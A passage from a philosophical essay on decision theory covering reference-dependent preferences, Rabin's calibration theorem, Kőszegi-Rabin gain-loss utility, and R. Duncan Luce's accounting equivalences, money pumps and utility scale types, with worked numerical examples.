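The hardest cases for all three rules are those in which the wording causes the feeling. A customer may be annoyed by a credit card surcharge but unmoved by losing a cash discount of the same size. Her annoyance is real, so it seems wrong to ignore it. But it justifies paying only what avoiding the annoyance is worth to her. If she would make a great effort to avoid the surcharge but almost none to get the discount, her annoyance probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

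### Outcomes that no act could produce

There is also a technical difficulty, because Savage's version of expected utility requires the agent to rank every possible assignment of outcomes to states of the world. This is called the rectangular field assumption. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* points out that the agent must then rank even acts on which rain causes a nuclear war.

Such acts are strange but imaginable. Once outcomes include the change, however, some of the required acts are contradictory. To explain Allais's choices, *Counterfactual Desirability* (Bradley and Stefánsson 2017) uses the outcome of receiving nothing when you could have had £2,400 for sure. Savage's agent must also rank an act that has this outcome even though nobody offered the agent £2,400. The agent must also rank an act that guarantees "1,500 after expecting 2,000", even though anyone who knowingly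 chose that act would expect 1,500. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's version has the same problem, because completeness covers every lottery over the outcomes, including those that give one outcome for certain.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* mention results similar to Savage's that avoid the assumption by adding structure to the set of prospects, and a 2018 proof by Gaifman and Liu that needs only two acts that each have the same outcome in every state.

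In Richard Jeffrey's theory, the agent ranks propositions instead. A proposition's value is the probability-weighted average of the values of the ways it could be true. For example, the value of "I receive 1,500" averages over receiving it as a surprise and receiving it as a disappointment. The agent need not rank an act that combines an outcome with circumstances that rule it out. *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes* (Mongin and Baccelli 2020) reports that Richard Bradley uses this framework throughout a 2017 book that largely endorses redescription.

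The impossible comparisons also limit what an observer can learn from an agent's choices. Suppose the observer sees the agent choose among final amounts, always with the reference point already fixed. These choices determine a separate utility function for each reference point, each with its own arbitrary unit and zero. From them, the observer can't tell whether the agent prefers 1,500 as a surprise to 1,500 as a disappointment, or by how much. To apply Dreier's rule, the observer would have to ask the agent and trust its answer.

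### Why final wealth alone fits behaviour badly

A theorist could avoid these problems by defining outcomes as final wealth. The best-known argument against doing so is Matthew Rabin's calibration theorem of 2000. If an expected-utility maximiser would, at every level of wealth, turn down a 50–50 bet to lose $100 or win $110, they must also turn down any 50–50 bet that risks losing $1,000, however large the prize.

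A little arithmetic shows why. Assume that each further dollar adds no more utility than the one before, and let G be the utility of the next $110 above the agent's present wealth. If the agent also refuses the bet when it is $110 richer, then the second $110 is worth less to it than the $100 just below. Those $100 are the upper part of the first $110, so they are worth at most 10/11 of G. The second $110 is therefore worth less than 10/11 of G, the third less than 10/11 of that, and so on. Even an infinite prize is worth no more than

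G × (1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + …) = 11G.

Each $110 the agent loses lowers its utility by at least 1.1 times as much as the $110 just above it. The first $990 of a loss therefore lowers its utility by at least 1.1G + 1.1²G + … + 1.1⁹G, or about 14.9G, which is more than any prize can make up for.

People refuse small bets of this kind even when they could easily afford to lose. Kőszegi and Rabin's *Reference-Dependent Risk Attitudes* cites a study by Barberis, Huang and Thaler in which most of the MBA students, financial advisers and very rich investors rejected an even bet to lose $500 or win $550. The investors' median financial wealth was over $10 million. Kőszegi and Rabin calculate that someone with a standard utility function and $1 million in lifetime wealth who rejects this bet would also reject an even chance of losing $4,000 or winning $100 trillion.

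The philosopher Brad Armendt, in *On Risk and Rationality*, thinks the theorem is less damaging for a theory of how one person should choose at one time. It applies only if the person now prefers to refuse the small bet at many other levels of wealth. Armendt might refuse the bet today, but he thinks he should take it if he had $100,000 more. But the refusals need not cover every level of wealth. In another of Rabin's examples, an agent refuses an even bet to lose $100 or win $105 at all levels up to $350,000. At a wealth of $340,000, the agent must then refuse an even bet to lose $4,000 or win $635,670. Armendt answers that even a range like this probably includes levels of wealth at which he would now accept the small bet.

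The economists James Cox and Vjollca Sadiraj replied in 2006 that Rabin's theorem is a problem only for expected utility of final wealth. One can also define utility on income, meaning the amounts the agent wins or loses in a given choice. Refusing the bet at every level of wealth then constrains the utility of only three amounts, −$100, $0 and $110. An agent that weights losses twice as heavily as gains refuses to risk $100 to win $110 at any wealth, but will risk $1,000 to win $2,100.

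This reply is correct about the axioms. But an agent with a curved utility function for income can choose differently in two problems that lead to the same final wealth, as people did in Kahneman and Tversky's problems with a bonus. The agent maximises expected utility within each problem, but we can still call it consistent across both only if we treat equal final amounts as different outcomes.

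Another approach weakens independence. Charles-Cadogan (2026), in *A Theory of Reference-Dependent Utility with Dispersion and Attenuation*, requires independence only when mixing the prospects neither changes the reference point nor moves any outcome across it. The model blocks Rabin's conclusion within a restricted class of preferences, because one of its axioms weakens the penalty on losses as the range of outcomes grows.

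### Consumption utility plus gain-loss utility

Kőszegi and Rabin combine final wealth and changes in one formula. If a person has wealth w and reference wealth r, her utility is

u(w | r) = m(w) + μ(m(w) − m(r)).

The first term, m(w), is ordinary consumption utility. The second is gain-loss utility, where μ has the shape of Kahneman and Tversky's value function. *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences*, an earlier paper by Kőszegi and Rabin (2004), explains why they want both terms. Losing a mug is unpleasant, but the owner also cares about having a mug to use the next day.

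They take the reference point to be what the person recently expected. If she expected several possible outcomes, she compares the actual result with each and averages the comparisons, weighted by probability. They also assume her expectations are correct, including those about her own behaviour.

One of their examples is a person who faces a 50% chance of having to pay $100 and can insure against it for $55. Suppose consumption utility equals dollars and losses count twice in the second term. If she expected to pay nothing, insurance is worth −55 − 110 = −165. Going without is worth half of (−100 − 200), or −150, so she declines. If she expected to pay $55 for insurance, paying it is no loss, and insurance is worth −55. Without insurance she gets either −100 − 90 = −190 or 0 + 55 = 55, an average of −67.5, so she buys. Her choice changes even though the possible final amounts are the same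 in both cases. If the outcomes include her expectation, she maximises expected utility both times.

This model makes the redescription pump harder to run, because to move a person's reference point, a shopkeeper must change what she correctly expects and not just the wording of his offer. Kőszegi and Rabin note, however, that their theory, which they intend as a description of behaviour, violates the "no-cycling" conditions that other economists had proposed as rules of rationality.

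Things change again when a person commits herself long before the outcome, because her choice then determines what she expects. Suppose she chooses a gamble that pays x with probability p and a larger amount y otherwise. Let consumption utility again equal money, and let losses count λ times as much as gains. With probability p(1 − p) she gets y and compares it with x, a gain of y − x. With the same probability she gets x and compares it with y, a loss of the same size. The gamble is therefore worth its average payoff minus

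(λ − 1) × p(1 − p) × (y − x).

The value she assigns to a gamble is no longer linear in the probabilities, so her preferences over gambles for money violate independence. O'Donoghue and Sprenger report a proof by Masatlioglu and Raymond that, as long as loss aversion is not too strong, preferences of this kind are a special case of rank-dependent utility, in which an outcome's weight depends on its rank among the possible outcomes. If loss aversion is stronger, she can violate dominance. With λ = 3, a free ticket with a 1% chance of $100 is worth 1 − 2 × 0.0099 × 100, or about −$0.98, to her, so she turns it down.

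### A real good or an error

Whether refusing the free ticket is foolish depends on what the second term in the formula measures. If it measures actual feelings, she gives up a small chance of money to avoid a likely disappointment. If she would feel nothing, she gives up that chance for no benefit.

There is some evidence that people have real feelings about gains and losses. Kőszegi and Rabin cite an experiment in which people who received $5 from a lottery that could have paid $9 reported both positive and negative emotions. O'Donoghue and Sprenger think it is natural to count gain-loss utility when judging what is good for people if it represents true pleasure and pain. But they doubt this conclusion because small changes in experimental procedure can lead people to count the same result as a gain or as a loss. People may also mispredict their feelings. Someone who doesn't realise she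 will soon get used to a loss may act as if losses mattered much more to her than they do.

So the second term is probably part good and part error, in proportions that vary by case. In the trade pump, an agent that goes from A to B to C and back may enjoy its small gains enough to make up for its losses and the fees. Nobody calls people irrational for paying to ride a merry-go-round, though they end up where they started. But if the agent doesn't feel this enjoyment, or overestimates it, it has paid the fees without getting enough in return.

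Armendt accepts that it is irrational to reverse a choice because someone has described it differently, but he argues that it can still be rational to treat gains and losses differently. A person who decides how much risk to take is choosing a strategy, and the strategy's starting point may reasonably affect how she values it. Decision theory could therefore recognise gains and losses without endorsing every way of fixing the reference point.

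He doesn't specify which ways are acceptable. One option, in the spirit of Broome's rule, is to allow only reference points based on a fact about the agent's situation, such as what it owns or has good reason to expect. The redescription pump wouldn't work on an agent that followed this rule, because rewording the options wouldn't change its reference point. The trade pump could still work, because the agent owns something different after each trade.

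## Luce's case for a special status quo without intransitive preferences

R. Duncan Luce made room for gains and losses without redescribing outcomes. His theories give the status quo a special place and keep preferences transitive, so a money pump that needs cyclic preferences doesn't work against an agent who follows them. But he gave up an assumption that expected utility requires, namely that an agent must be indifferent between equivalent gambles that are structured differently.

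### Four principles behind expected utility

Luce (1990), in *Rational Versus Plausible Accounting Equivalences in Preference Judgments*, finds four separate principles in subjective expected utility, the version of the theory in which the agent's own beliefs supply the probabilities:

- Transitivity, as before.
- Monotonicity: replacing a consequence of a gamble with a better one makes the gamble better. The consequence may itself be a gamble.
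- Likelihood dominance: making the better of two consequences more likely makes the gamble better.
- Accounting equivalence: the agent is indifferent between two gambles that give the same consequences under the same conditions, whatever the order of the events.

If the agent ranks a rich enough set of gambles, these principles together imply that it maximises subjective expected utility. Conversely, any agent that maximises subjective expected utility satisfies these principles, and so accepts every accounting equivalence.

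Suppose a ticket pays $100 unless two coins both land tails. In a one-step layout, someone tosses both coins, and three of the four equally likely results pay $100. In a two-step layout, someone tosses the first coin, and heads pays $100, while tails leads to a second toss for the same prize. The fourth principle requires the agent to value the ticket equally under both layouts. Monotonicity doesn't, because it only compares gambles with the same layout. For example, if the agent prefers $40 to a single toss for $100, monotonicity implies that replacing the second toss with $40 improves the two-step ticket.

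The usual axioms hide this distinction because independence combines monotonicity with an accounting equivalence. It mixes prospects in stages and then treats the result as a single list of probabilities. Fishburn and Wakker attribute von Neumann and Morgenstern's oversight to mixing whole classes of equally good lotteries instead of single ones.

Luce kept transitivity, although some experiments seemed to count against it. In one well-known design, people choose between a likely modest prize and an unlikely large one with the same average payoff. Between a third and a half of them choose the likely prize but put a higher price on the unlikely one. These responses violate transitivity only if the price people state for a gamble is the sum they would find equally good if they had to choose between the two. Later experiments gave Luce reason to doubt that these amounts are the same.

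Luce was more willing to drop likelihood dominance, which Daniel Ellsberg had cast doubt on in 1961. The proof uses it mainly to make the probabilities add up, so a theory without it has weights instead of probabilities. But Luce thought accounting equivalence was the least plausible of the four principles, and the least studied. He observes that anyone who has taught decision theory knows that many students can recognize only the simplest equivalences.

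### What the Allais choices count against

Theorists usually take Allais's problem as evidence against independence, or against monotonicity. Luce thinks this blames the wrong principle. To see why, let K be a gamble with a 10/11 chance of 500 million and a 1/11 chance of nothing. One can then write all four of Allais's options in two steps:

| Option | With an 11% chance | With an 89% chance |
|---|---|---|
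| 100 million for sure | 100 million | 100 million |
| 10% chance of 500 million, 89% chance of 100 million | K | 100 million |
| 11% chance of 100 million | 100 million | nothing |
| 10% chance of 500 million | K | nothing |

Within each pair, the options differ only in the middle column. By monotonicity, an agent that prefers 100 million to K should choose the first option in both pairs, and an agent that prefers K should choose the second in both. But many people choose the first option in the top pair and the second in the bottom pair.

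But experimenters had shown people the one-step versions. People's choices in these experiments violate monotonicity only if they also find each one-step option exactly as good as its two-step counterpart, as accounting equivalence requires. So at least one of the two principles fails, but the choices don't show which. Luce knew of only a few experiments that kept the two-step layout, and their results supported monotonicity. If those results are right, he concludes, Allais's problem shows only that people don't treat formally equivalent gambles as equally good.

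Two years later, Luce (1992) reached a similar conclusion in *Where Does Subjective Expected Utility Fail Descriptively?*. He reviewed the evidence against transitivity and monotonicity in light of newer data and decided that both hold up. Weber and Bottom, in *An empirical evaluation of the transitivity, monotonicity, accounting, and conjoint axioms*, found the same division in people's judgments of how risky lotteries were, which were transitive and apparently monotonic but violated the accounting assumption. However, *Using eye tracking to examine strategies for evaluating compound lotteries* reports that people do reduce two-step lotteries to one step.

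### A utility function with a fixed zero

Luce did not throw out every accounting equivalence. He thought that people might respect the three simplest:

- Idempotence: a gamble that pays the same whatever happens is as good as that payment.
- Complementarity: "$10 if it rains, otherwise $5" is as good as "$5 if it doesn't rain, otherwise $10".
- Event commutativity: if a prize requires two events, it doesn't matter which of them someone checks first.

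Together with transitivity, monotonicity and some technical assumptions, these lead to a rank-dependent formula. If a is at least as good as b, a gamble that gives a when event E happens and b otherwise has utility

U = S(E)U(a) + [1 − S(E)]U(b).

S(E) is a weight between 0 and 1. It need not be a probability, so the weights of "rain" and "no rain" may add up to less than 1. With more than two outcomes, each outcome's weight is the weight of getting at least that much minus the weight of getting more.

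Luce found this formula inadequate because it has no place for the status quo. He therefore added a special consequence, e, which stands for no change from the status quo. The formula above still applies when all the consequences are gains, and a matching one applies when all are losses. For a gain a if E happens and a loss b otherwise, the utility is

U = S⁺(E)U(a) + S⁻(not E)U(b).

The weights for gains and losses are separate functions and need not add up to one. In *Rank- and Sign-Dependent Linear Utility Models for Finite First-Order Gambles*, Luce and Fishburn (1991) extended the theory to gambles with any finite number of outcomes. Tversky and Kahneman independently arrived at essentially the same formula in their 1992 version of prospect theory.

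Suppose, in an example invented here, that an agent values money at face value, so U($x) = x for gains and losses alike. It gives a gain of probability p the weight p², and a loss of probability p the weight p. It refuses an even bet to win or lose $100, because the bet is worth 0.25 × 100 − 0.5 × 100 = −25. With the loss still at $100, the prize would have to exceed $200 for the agent to accept. The agent behaves as if it were loss averse because it weights gains and losses differently, even though its utility function is a straight line. Luce points to this as a difference from the original prospect theory, which needs an asymmetric value function to get the same result.

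This agent also makes Allais's choices if its utility flattens out for huge sums, so that 500 million is worth 2 and 100 million is worth 1. In the first pair, the gamble is worth 0.10² × 2 + (0.99² − 0.10²) × 1, or about 0.990, which is less than the 1 for a sure 100 million. In the second pair, a 10% chance of 500 million is worth 0.10² × 2 = 0.02, which is more than the 0.11² × 1, or about 0.012, for an 11% chance of 100 million. The agent doesn't violate monotonicity. In the two-step layout, it values K at (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, which is more than the 1 for 100 million, so it prefers the option with K in both pairs.

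Adding a constant to every utility, which is harmless under expected utility, can change choices when the weights don't add up to one. The agent accepts an even bet to win $100 or lose $40, since 25 − 20 = 5 is better than e, which has utility 0. If we add 100 to every utility, the bet is worth 0.25 × 200 + 0.5 × 60 = 80 and e is worth 100, so the agent would refuse. Luce gives a short proof of the general point. Put e in place of both a and b, and the formula becomes

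U(e) = [S⁺(E) + S⁻(not E)]U(e).

This can hold only if the weights add up to one or U(e) is zero. So the status quo fixes the zero and only the unit remains arbitrary, which makes U a ratio scale, like length.

### The die gamble and the irrational axiom

Luce's theory also needs joint receipt, an operation written ⊕. The expression g ⊕ h stands for getting both g and h, whether they are sums of money, goods or gambles. His example of how the parts fit together is a gamble on one roll of a die:

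| Roll | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | +$10 | +$1 | $0 | −$5 | −$25 | −$100 |

The agent first groups the results by sign, which turns the gamble into a two-step gamble. With a fair die, the first step gives a one-in-three chance of a gamble between $10 and $1, a one-in-six chance of no change, and a one-in-two chance of a gamble among the three losses. Luce assumes that the agent is indifferent between the original gamble and the two-step version, and he counts this indifference as an axiom of rationality.

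The next axiom simplifies each part by separating out a sure amount. For example, a gamble between $10 and $1 is as good as a sure $1 together with a gamble between $9 and nothing. Luce regards this axiom too as highly rational, and the rank-dependent weights come from it. For the agent with squared weights, the gains part is worth 1 + 0.25 × 9 = 3.25. The same step separates a sure loss of $5 from the gamble among the three losses.

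His remaining rationality axioms cover transitivity, monotonicity for gambles with two consequences, and the orderly behaviour of joint receipt.

He calls the last axiom, decomposition, irrational. It says that the agent is indifferent between the die gamble and the joint receipt of two independent gambles. In one, it rolls a die and receives the gains part on a 1 or 2, and nothing otherwise. In the other, it rolls a second die and receives the losses part on a 4, 5 or 6, and nothing otherwise. Using two dice changes the prospect. The agent can now both win and lose, which happens one time in six, and the chance of no change rises from one in six to one in three.

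With decomposition, the gains part of the die gamble contributes (1/3)² × 3.25, or about 0.36, to its value. The losses average about −43.33 and have a weight of ½, so they contribute about −21.67. The total is about −21.3, a little worse than the gamble's average payoff of −19.8.

Luce adopted decomposition as a description of how people think. He cites a 1968 experiment by Slovic and Lichtenstein in which most people did not distinguish a gamble with both a gain and a loss from the corresponding pair of separate gambles. *A Note on Deriving Rank-Dependent Utility Using Additive Joint Receipts* (Luce and Fishburn, 1995) reports that a later experiment also supports decomposition.

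Decomposition isn't the only irrational element. In the 1990 theory, utility is additive over joint receipt:

U(g ⊕ h) = U(g) + U(h).

Luce lists the axioms behind this equation as rational, but he admits that the equation is not, because a rational agent would combine the two gambles into one before evaluating them. He says that hardly anyone does this. People who insure both a car and a house evaluate each risk separately, and he had never met anyone who claimed to combine them.

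Additivity also causes a technical problem that Tversky and Kahneman spotted. If getting $2 and $3 together is simply getting $5, then utility must be proportional to money, and a second million would be worth as much as the first. Luce and Fishburn's 1995 note solves this for gains by subtracting a term:

U(x ⊕ y) = U(x) + U(y) − U(x)U(y)/C.

Here C is a positive constant that utility never reaches. If sums of money simply add up, then U(x) = C(1 − e^(−kx)) for some positive k, where e is now the base of natural logarithms. This curve rises more and more slowly, as economists expect. A parallel formula works for losses. But Luce and Fishburn prove that one cannot use these curves, let sums of money add up and add utilities across gains and losses all at once. They call the mixed case an open problem, though a theory about gains and losses should cover it.

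### What remains of the coherence argument

As long as the status quo stays fixed, the cyclic pump can't work on a Luce agent. Every trade the agent strictly prefers moves it to a gamble with a higher utility, so no series of such trades can lead back to the start.

A transitive ranking from each reference point isn't enough to prevent a money pump. Munro and Sugden's agent had one, and the trade pump worked by moving the reference point. Additivity gives Luce's 1990 theory a further defence. Suppose a Luce agent accepts three trades that together return everything it gave up, and that its status quo resets after each one. Each trade is a change with positive utility, so the three utilities add up to more than zero. By additivity, this sum is also the utility of receiving all three changes together. But together they amount to no change, which has a utility of zero. The agent therefore can't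 have preferred all three trades.

The argument assumes that losing a thing exactly cancels getting it. Under Luce's axioms, every item has an opposite that cancels it, but he doubts that gaining something and later losing it feels like no change. The assumption also excludes an agent that minds losing a mug more than it enjoys getting one. If the loss exactly cancels the gain, the two count equally, so loss aversion disappears from sure trades and survives only in the weights for gambles.

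Even if a Luce agent avoids cycles, it doesn't maximise expected utility, and the money-pump argument for transitivity gives it no reason to do so. A defender of expected utility has to show separately that the agent should treat formally equivalent gambles alike.

The standard models make this step hard to see. Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Combining additive representations on subsets into an overall representation*, consider three descriptions of one gamble, where A, B and C are events of which exactly one will happen:

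- $10 if A, $10 if B, nothing if C
- $10 if B, $10 if A, nothing if C
- $10 if A or B, nothing if C

All three descriptions assign the same payoffs to the same states of the world, so Savage's theory treats them as a single act and can't represent an agent that prefers one to another. Luce writes gambles as lists, and different lists can have different values. The third description merges two events that have the same payoff. Theorists call indifference to this merging "coalescing". Marley and Luce (2005) write in *Independence Properties Vis-à-Vis Several Utility Representations* that the "bottom line" is identical, but people need not perceive the two as equally good.

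An agent can accept quite a few equivalences without becoming an expected-utility maximiser. The agent with squared weights accepts the three simple ones and coalescing. It is also indifferent when someone splits a one-step gamble on gains into two steps by setting aside the worst outcome first, but not when someone sets aside the best outcome first. Marley and Luce report that if an agent has weights of this general kind, satisfies idempotence, and is indifferent whichever outcome of a three-outcome gamble is set aside first, its weights must add up like probabilities. It then maximises expected utility, at least for gains. The dispute is therefore about a small number of specific equivalences, including the one that the agent with squared weights rejects.

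### Wakker's objection and an earlier answer

In *Luce's Paradigm for Decision under Uncertainty*, a review of Luce's book *Utility of Gains and Losses*, Wakker (2000) admires the theory as a description of behaviour. But he writes that almost everyone will agree that differences between equivalent descriptions "do not have any normative basis". On this view, Luce's theory explains how people depart from rationality but gives them no reason to do so.

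Wakker's other difficulty concerns monotonicity, which Luce often presents as almost self-evident. Monotonicity follows from two principles about choices over time, and theorists usually regard it as equivalent to them. Consequentialism requires an agent making a later choice to ignore the branches that chance has already ruled out. Dynamic consistency requires the agent to make that choice as it planned at the start. Suppose an agent would choose K over 100 million once it had reached the 11% branch of Allais's problem. Consequentialism implies that it would make the same choice whatever the 89% branch would have paid. Dynamic consistency then implies that it must plan that choice from the start, so it ranks the complete gambles the same way. Wakker cites experiments that cast doubt on both principles as descriptions of how people choose. Many theorists of non-expected utility also reject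 one of them as a requirement of rationality, so Luce's starting point is more contested than he suggests.

Luce and von Winterfeldt (1994) had already addressed the first difficulty in *What Common Ground Exists for Descriptive, Prescriptive, and Normative Utility Theories?* They argue that expected utility is likely to give consistent and rational answers within one way of structuring a problem, but perhaps not across different structures. Kahneman and Tversky's two problems with a bonus fit this pattern.

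They sort the axioms into three groups: preference rationality and structural rationality, which are both mandatory for an ideally rational agent, and quasi-rationality, which is suspect. They are more lenient about actual decisions, advising people to comply fully with preference rationality, modify structural rationality, and accept enough quasi-rationality to give the status quo a primary role and divide problems into gains and losses.

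Luce and von Winterfeldt concede Wakker's point about the ideal agent and defend the status quo only as part of good advice for people. That defense is reasonable for someone who has to structure a messy decision somehow and finds it natural to think in gains and losses. It would not excuse an agent that could see at once that two gambles were equivalent and still preferred one of them.

Evidence also suggests that the layout itself makes gambles hard to evaluate. In *Simplicity Equivalents*, Oprea (2022) asked people to value sure payments split up to look like lotteries. Their valuations still showed the typical patterns of prospect theory, including apparent loss aversion where nobody could lose anything. Oprea concludes that much of this behaviour may be due more to the complexity of evaluating lotteries than to attitudes to risk. If so, many people who respond to the layout are making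 a mistake they would want to correct.

### Charging a Luce agent for a change of layout

Someone who chooses how a gamble is laid out can make money from a Luce agent. For example, a ticket pays $100 unless two coins both land tails, and the agent weights a gain by the square of its probability. Laid out in one step, the ticket is a three-in-four chance of $100, which the agent values at 0.75² × 100 = $56.25. Laid out in two steps, heads on the first toss wins $100 and has a weight of 0.5² = 0.25, while tails leads to a second toss worth 0.25 × 100 = $25. The agent then values the ticket at 0.25 × 100 + 0.75 × 25 = $43.75.

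The agent holds a voucher for $56 that pays out at the end of the day, so its status quo does not change in the meantime. The exploiter describes the ticket in one step, and the agent trades the voucher for it. The exploiter then describes the same ticket in two steps, and the agent trades it for a voucher for $44. The agent has now lost $12 for certain. The exploiter can repeat this with tickets for smaller prizes, and each round takes up to 22% of what the agent has left. After ten rounds, the agent has about $5.

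Each swap follows the agent's preferences, and those preferences are transitive. The loss comes from the step between the swaps, when the exploiter turned the one-step ticket into a two-step ticket without the agent's agreement. If he had offered this as a trade, the agent would have refused to go from 56.25 to 43.75. The redescription pump worked the same way, except that the exploiter moved the reference point instead of changing the layout.

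An agent that knows both layouts can't be led through a cycle of trades, but it may still pay. If it holds the two-step ticket, it will give up to $12.50 to have the coins tossed together. On Gustafsson's approach, this looks like knowingly paying for what it could have had for free, provided that rationality requires indifference between the layouts. A person might have a real reason to pay, such as a dislike of suspense. Luce notes that people may care which event comes first, and that theories like his leave time out. But the agent in the example has no such reason and pays because of its weights.

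Additivity over joint receipt exposes the agent to a sure loss in another way. Suppose the agent values a ticket that pays $100 on heads at $25, and a ticket that pays $100 on tails also at $25. If it evaluates them in isolation, as people do with car and house insurance, it will sell the pair for $51, even when both tickets are for the same toss and together guarantee $100. This kind of sure loss requires tickets that offset each other. Diecidue and Wakker (2002) proved that, if payments are measured in utility, rank-dependent agents are the only ones safe from sure losses built out of bets that rise and fall together.

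The agent could protect itself against vouchers and coins by putting every gamble into one-step form before choosing. But if it keeps its squared weights, it must then give up monotonicity for two-step gambles, which leaves it open to a different pump. Suppose it holds the gamble from Allais's first pair, worth 0.990, and pays a small fee to swap this for a sure 100 million, worth 1. The exploiter now starts the draw. With an 89% chance, the original gamble would have paid 100 million too, so the agent has lost the fee for nothing. Otherwise, the exploiter offers to exchange the 100 million for K, which the agent values at 1.65, so it pays a second fee to switch. In either case, the agent gets what the original gamble would have given it, minus one or two fees.

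A Luce agent that knew about the two steps from the start would not lose money here. It would value the original gamble at 0.11² × 1.65 + (1 − 0.11²) × 1, or about 1.008, and would not pay to get rid of it. The agent that reduces everything to one step can avoid the second fee only by refusing K after the draw has begun. Consequentialism forbids this because the closed 89% branch would be influencing the agent's choice.

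## Luce's non-unique utility scales and when a status-quo description is harmless

The redescription pump works because moving an agent's reference point changes how it ranks the same final amounts. With a few utility functions the ranking stays the same, so an agent that has one of them can measure outcomes as gains and losses without being vulnerable to that pump. Luce arrived at the same functions while asking how far people's preferences determine the utility numbers that theorists assign to them.

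### Scale types

Theorists pair a representation theorem with a uniqueness theorem, which identifies all the assignments of numbers that fit an agent's preferences equally well. The psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales by how freely one may change the numbers, and four of his types are relevant to utility:

- Ordinal: any change that keeps the numbers in order is harmless.
- Interval: one may multiply by a positive number and add any number, as with expected utility.
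- Ratio: one may only multiply by a positive number, as with length or with utility in Luce's 1990 theory.
- Absolute: one may change nothing. A count of the people in a room is an example.

*Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* uses the example of length to explain that the type of a scale also depends on a convention. Two boards of 2 and 3 metres, laid end to end, measure 5 metres. We could instead record each length as 2 raised to the number of metres, which gives 4 and 8 for the boards and 32 for the pair. Laying boards end to end then corresponds to multiplying their numbers, since 4 × 8 = 32. These numbers order lengths as metres do, but no change of unit turns one set into the other. Length has a ratio scale only if we decide to represent joining by addition.

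### Three ways to add up utilities

Luce (2010), in *Interpersonal comparisons of utility for 2 of 3 types of people*, makes a similar point about joint receipt, or getting two things at once. He allows the formula for utility to include multiplication as well as addition:

U(x ⊕ y) = U(x) + U(y) + δU(x)U(y),

where δ is −1, 0 or 1. With δ = 0, this is the additive rule of his 1990 theory. With δ = −1, it is the rule that Luce and Fishburn proposed for gains in 1995, if we measure utility as a fraction of the ceiling C. The new version applies a single formula to gains, losses and mixtures of the two.

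All three versions can describe the same preferences over bundles. Suppose g is an additive scale, so that g(x ⊕ y) = g(x) + g(y), and let k be any positive number. If U = e^(kg) − 1, then 1 + U turns joint receipt into multiplication:

1 + U(x ⊕ y) = [1 + U(x)][1 + U(y)].

Multiplying this out gives the formula with δ = 1. If U = 1 − e^(−kg), the same steps with 1 − U give the formula with δ = −1.

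For example, take two items with values 1 and 2 on the additive scale, so that the pair has value 3. On the scale 2^g − 1, the three values are 1, 3 and 7, and the formula gives 1 + 3 + 1 × 3 = 7. On the scale 1 − 2^(−g), they are ½, ¾ and ⅞, and the formula gives ½ + ¾ − ⅜ = ⅞. All three scales give the same order, but the gaps between values are equal on the additive scale, grow on 2^g − 1 and shrink on 1 − 2^(−g). None of the scales is an affine transformation of another, and no choice among sure bundles can be evidence for one over the others.

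An agent's choices among gambles can reveal both δ and k. Luce assumes that the utility of a chance of a gain is the utility of the gain multiplied by the weight of the event that yields it. Suppose sums of money add up, so that g is a number of dollars, and consider a coin toss for $100 in which each side has a weight of ½. An agent with U = g finds the toss as good as a sure $50. With U = 1 − e^(−0.01g) the equally good sure sum is about $38, and with U = e^(0.01g) − 1 it is about $62. Other values of k give other sums.

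Luce calls the scales with δ = 1 and δ = −1 absolute, and his *Inherent individual differences in utility* (2011) argues that any change to U would break the formula. This is too strong for joint receipt alone, because one can still change k. For example, replacing 2^g − 1 with 4^g − 1 gives 3, 15 and 63 for the two items and the pair, which still satisfy the formula because 3 + 15 + 3 × 15 = 63. The 2010 paper mentions this remaining freedom and uses gambles to remove it.

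Even then, the scale is absolute only because Luce chose a unit. In his initial equation, the coefficient of the last term can have any size, and he rescales U to make it 1 or −1. For an agent with δ = −1, this means measuring the utility of every gain as a fraction of an upper bound that no gain can reach.

### Luce's test and the three types of people

Luce thinks that people differ in δ and that a simple choice would reveal each person's value. Take four payments of $110, $50, $30 and $20. A coin decides between two of them and the other two, and the person chooses how to pair them:

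- $110 with $50, or $30 with $20: an even chance of $160 or $50
- $110 with $30, or $50 with $20: an even chance of $140 or $70

Both gambles pay $105 on average, but the first has the wider spread. In general, let the four payments be x, x′, y and y′ in descending order, with a weight of ½ on each side of the coin. When we apply Luce's formula to each pair, the separate utilities cancel and the first gamble exceeds the second by

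½δ[U(x) − U(y′)][U(x′) − U(y)].

Both brackets are positive, so the sign depends only on δ. Someone with δ = 1 chooses the wider spread, someone with δ = −1 chooses the narrower one, and someone with δ = 0 is indifferent between them. Luce calls these types risk-seeking, risk-averse and risk-neutral.

Luce also has a test that doesn't require an event with a weight of exactly ½. A person chooses between one gamble that pays two prizes together and two independent gambles that pay one prize each. All three gambles have the same chance of winning. The risk-seeking type prefers the single gamble, and the risk-averse type prefers the separate ones.

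Luce had little data to support his classification of people by risk attitude. He considered himself risk-averse about money and guessed that regular gamblers are risk-seeking. When he informally polled the audiences at three talks, most academics seemed risk-averse, a few risk-seeking, and very few, if any, risk-neutral. He also suspected that a person's type might differ between domains such as money and mountain climbing. "Serious data are needed," he wrote in 2010, and in 2011 he still described the classification as empirically unproven. Meanwhile, Han Bleichrodt was fitting related models to data from mid-level executives.

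If the types exist, averaging people's utilities can create a false reference point. Luce plots the average for an equal mixture of risk-averse and risk-seeking people with the same exponent. Each person's curve bends the same way everywhere, but the average curve reverses its bend at exactly zero, as if the status quo were special to them. With nine risk-averse people for every risk-seeking one, the reversal occurs at a large gain instead.

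Luce uses the absolute scales mainly to compare utilities between people, which economists have often considered impossible. He proposes that a gain to one person equals a gain to another when both have the same U. If two risk-averse people have exponents of 0.02 and 0.01, then $100 for the first matches $200 for the second. Luce finds it plausible that the second person is richer. Between a risk-averse and a risk-seeking person, comparisons work only for utilities between −1 and 1. They don't work at all for risk-neutral people, whose unit of utility remains arbitrary.

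This proposal assumes that a utility of 1 means the same for everyone. Two risk-averse people both have a ceiling of 1 because Luce chose the unit that way, and their choices don't show that the ceilings are equally high. One might care far more about everything than the other and still make the same choices.

### When moving the status quo changes nothing

Suppose an agent has one utility function u for changes in wealth, with u(0) = 0, and always applies it from its current wealth. At each status quo it maximises the expected value of u. If its status quo falls by c, every final amount becomes a change that is larger by c. The agent therefore ranks final amounts as before only if u(x + c) and u(x) rank all gambles alike. Because expected utility is an interval scale, this requires

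u(x + c) = a(c)u(x) + b(c),

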